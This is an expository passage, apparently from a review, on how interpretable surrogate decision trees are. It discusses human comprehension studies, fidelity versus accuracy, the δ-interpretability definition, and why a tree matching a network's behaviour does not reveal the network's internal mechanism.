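None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. Lage and colleagues also excluded more than half of the 900 recruits for failing the practice questions or taking too long, so the results come from people who are fairly comfortable with logic. Still, the results suggest that a tree made shallower by adding composite facts may be no quicker to use.

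In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) measured comprehension directly instead of relying on depth. They used trees to teach people to recognise suspected cancer, then trained a model to predict from a tree's characteristics how well people would understand it. When they used this model to choose trees in further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, people's understanding and classifications improved.

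### Equivalent rules can lead to different decisions

Fidelity depends only on a surrogate's outputs, so rewriting the surrogate in an equivalent form doesn't change its fidelity, but it can change what people do with it. *What do we even know about interpretability?* (Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, 2024) reports an experiment in which people saw a single model in two logically equivalent forms, a set of "and" rules joined by "or" and a points-based score. People relied more on the score but made more costly errors with it. When the points were not whole numbers, which made the score look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

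A decision tree resembles the first form, since each path to a positive leaf is an "and" rule. The experiment didn't test trees, but it shows that a simple appearance can encourage people to rely on a model when they shouldn't, and no fidelity score would detect this effect.

People's preferences are also an unreliable guide to how well they understand a model. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 participants tried to predict an agent's actions from different kinds of explanation. They predicted significantly better with a tree than with text, yet they rated one of the text versions as more useful. Participants with little computing experience, however, predicted better with that text than with the tree. A tree that works for engineers may therefore be the wrong choice for the public.

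To test whether a high score means that people understand the model, researchers would have to show people a surrogate tree and ask them to predict the original model's behaviour. Few studies do this. In Friedler and colleagues' experiment, the tree was itself the model, and participants in *ReShap* only had to work out the tree's action, not the agent's. Wang and colleagues came closer by asking people to predict a car's steering from rules extracted from its network, but people did only moderately better than chance.

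### Finding a hidden tree is a different task

The results of *Pando* also get worse with depth, but they measure how well an automated investigator can infer a model's decision rule, rather than how hard a tree is to read. The study fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following hidden trees of depth 1 to 4. Each input described ten named features. The investigator, also a language model, saw the decisions on ten inputs and proposed a rule, which another language model applied to 90 more inputs. Some investigators also received the output of an interpretability tool. The table shows the range of average accuracy across eight investigators, for models that had no training in explaining their decisions.

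| Depth of the hidden tree | Investigators' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% to 97% |
| 2 | 79% to 90% |
| 3 | 64% to 71% |
| 4 | 57% to 61% |

At depth 4, the investigators did little better than someone who always gave the more common answer, which could be right up to about 60% of the time. But they never saw the tree and had to infer it from ten examples, which can reach at most ten of its 16 leaves. A program that considered only decision trees consistent with the examples did no better, at 58.2%, and all the methods improved with more examples. The main obstacle at depth 4 was therefore a lack of information. Someone who reads a fitted surrogate tree doesn't face this problem, so we can't use these results to set a limit on the depth of a readable tree.

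### What a person grasps in a small tree

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks why people consider trees interpretable. Räz distinguishes understanding the function a model computes from understanding its inner workings, and focuses on the function. A tree divides all possible inputs into regions and gives every input in a region the same answer. People can grasp this function because a short list of conditions describes each region, and a diagram shows how the regions fit together.

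Linear models are interpretable for a different reason. A given change in a feature has the same effect on the output everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves around one input knows how it behaves around all of them. A reader can't work out what a tree does in one region from what it does in another, so someone who has checked three paths of a surrogate tree still has to read the rest. This may be why the number of leaves matters so much in Piltaver and colleagues' ratings.

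Räz limits the claim to small trees, because a tree of unlimited size can match an arbitrarily complicated function on any finite set of data. Interpretability declines gradually as the tree grows, with no exact cut-off. A large number of available features is less of a problem, since a reader can ignore any feature that the tree doesn't test. This advantage is weaker for surrogates, because a feature missing from the tree may well affect the model's answer.

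### Two networks with the same behaviour

Even a tree that matches a model's behaviour perfectly doesn't reveal how the model works. In *Pando*, the researchers knew which tree each model had learned to follow. They kept only models that reproduced their tree's decisions with more than 95% accuracy, but they explicitly don't claim that the models represent their rules internally as trees.

A smaller example shows why this matters. Suppose two networks both refuse a prompt if exactly one of the facts A and B is true. Each network has two internal units:

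- In network 1, the first unit is on if only A is true, and the second is on if only B is true. The network refuses if either unit is on.
- In network 2, the first unit is on if at least one fact is true, and the second is on if both are. The network refuses if the first unit is on and the second is off.

The same depth-2 tree has a fidelity of 100% for both networks. But they respond differently if a researcher forces the second unit off:

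| A | B | Both networks, unchanged | Network 1, second unit off | Network 2, second unit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| True | False | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| False | True | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| True | True | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

Removing the second unit makes network 1 refuse less often and network 2 refuse more often. An engineer who wanted to reduce refusals by editing the network would need to know which of the two they had, and could not find out by running ordinary test prompts, however many they tried.

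Claims about a model therefore need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model will probably refuse this prompt | A high score on held-out prompts of the same kind |
| Mentioning a weapon makes the model refuse | Adding or removing the mention, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and running the model again |
| A particular unit detects weapons and causes refusals | Changing the unit's activation and checking whether refusals change |

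A surrogate tree's score directly supports only the first claim. The second may be false even if the tree's first split is on weapons, because the model may respond to the violent language that usually appears with them. Supporting the third requires experiments inside the network, such as those where researchers switched off neurons in an Othello model or replaced them with trees. This limit is one reason Rudin calls the word "explanation" misleading for a separate model that only reproduces most of a black box's behaviour.

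### Faithful to the model or useful for the task

Some people use a surrogate to learn about the world, such as what drives medical costs. Fidelity can mislead them because it is calculated without the true answers. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the linear surrogate matched the network closely but predicted actual costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on them.

Eshbaugh argues that the network's advantage lies in the part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses. This explains why the surrogate does worse than the network, but not why it does worse than another linear model. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same examples, they could differ only if the network's errors followed a linear pattern in the features. So either the surrogate reproduced the network's systematic mistakes, or the two fits used different data.

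A second experiment shows that fidelity is a poor guide to accuracy when the data change. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, then measured the root-mean-square errors of the network and a linear surrogate on that range and on the lowest and highest tenths.

| Income group | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
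|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity is nearly the same for the middle and highest groups, but the network's error is almost 80% larger in the highest group, where the surrogate is more accurate than the network. Eshbaugh didn't test trees, but a tree's fidelity also doesn't measure how accurate the model is.

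Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, define interpretability by usefulness instead. They start with a simple "target model", such as a small tree, and a procedure that passes information to it from a complex model. The target model may change its questions or weights, but it must remain the same kind of model. If its error on the task is e before the procedure and e′ afterwards, the procedure is δ-interpretable when

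e′ ≤ δ × e.

A smaller δ is better, and a δ above 1 allows the target model to get worse. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the procedure to a parent judging a teacher by testing the child before and after the lesson. The target can also be a person, such as an engineer in their study who used a list of rules to improve a semiconductor manufacturing process.

Some results already discussed look quite different by this standard. Training on a neural network's outputs reduced the error of Frosst and Hinton's tree on handwritten digits from 5.55% to 3.24%, which gives a δ of 0.58. In the insurance example, the share of variance that the linear model fails to explain rises from 0.22 to 0.33 when it is trained on the network's predictions instead of the true costs. This gives a δ of 1.5, even though the surrogate has high fidelity.

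Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition suits someone who wants a better simple model, but not someone who wants to audit the complex one. If a spam filter wrongly flags newsletters, a tree that copies this error becomes worse at recognising spam, so δ rises, but the tree shows the auditor what is wrong with the filter. The value of δ also depends on how well the two models suit each other. In experiments with handwritten digits, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that the most complex model was not always the best teacher for a given simple one.

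### The case for a limited summary

A summary of a model's behaviour can be useful even if it doesn't explain how the model works. Räz argues that nobody can understand why a model behaves as it does without some idea of what it does. People affected by a model's decisions also need to know what those decisions are before they can challenge them.

Simple descriptions of behaviour have exposed serious faults. Lage and colleagues recall a model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care could have sent these patients home. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a neural network that detected malicious software very accurately, mainly by relying on poor or missing comments in the code.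 An attacker could presumably evade it by writing better comments. In both cases, one sentence about the model's behaviour is enough to show the problem, without any analysis of its neurons.

However, a surrogate tree might miss either fault. If few patients in the data had asthma, greedy fitting might leave out the question about it, as with any rare exception. A hospital could still use the tree to look for suspicious rules, as long as it knew which patients the researcher had tested the tree on and how often the tree disagreed with the model for patients with asthma.
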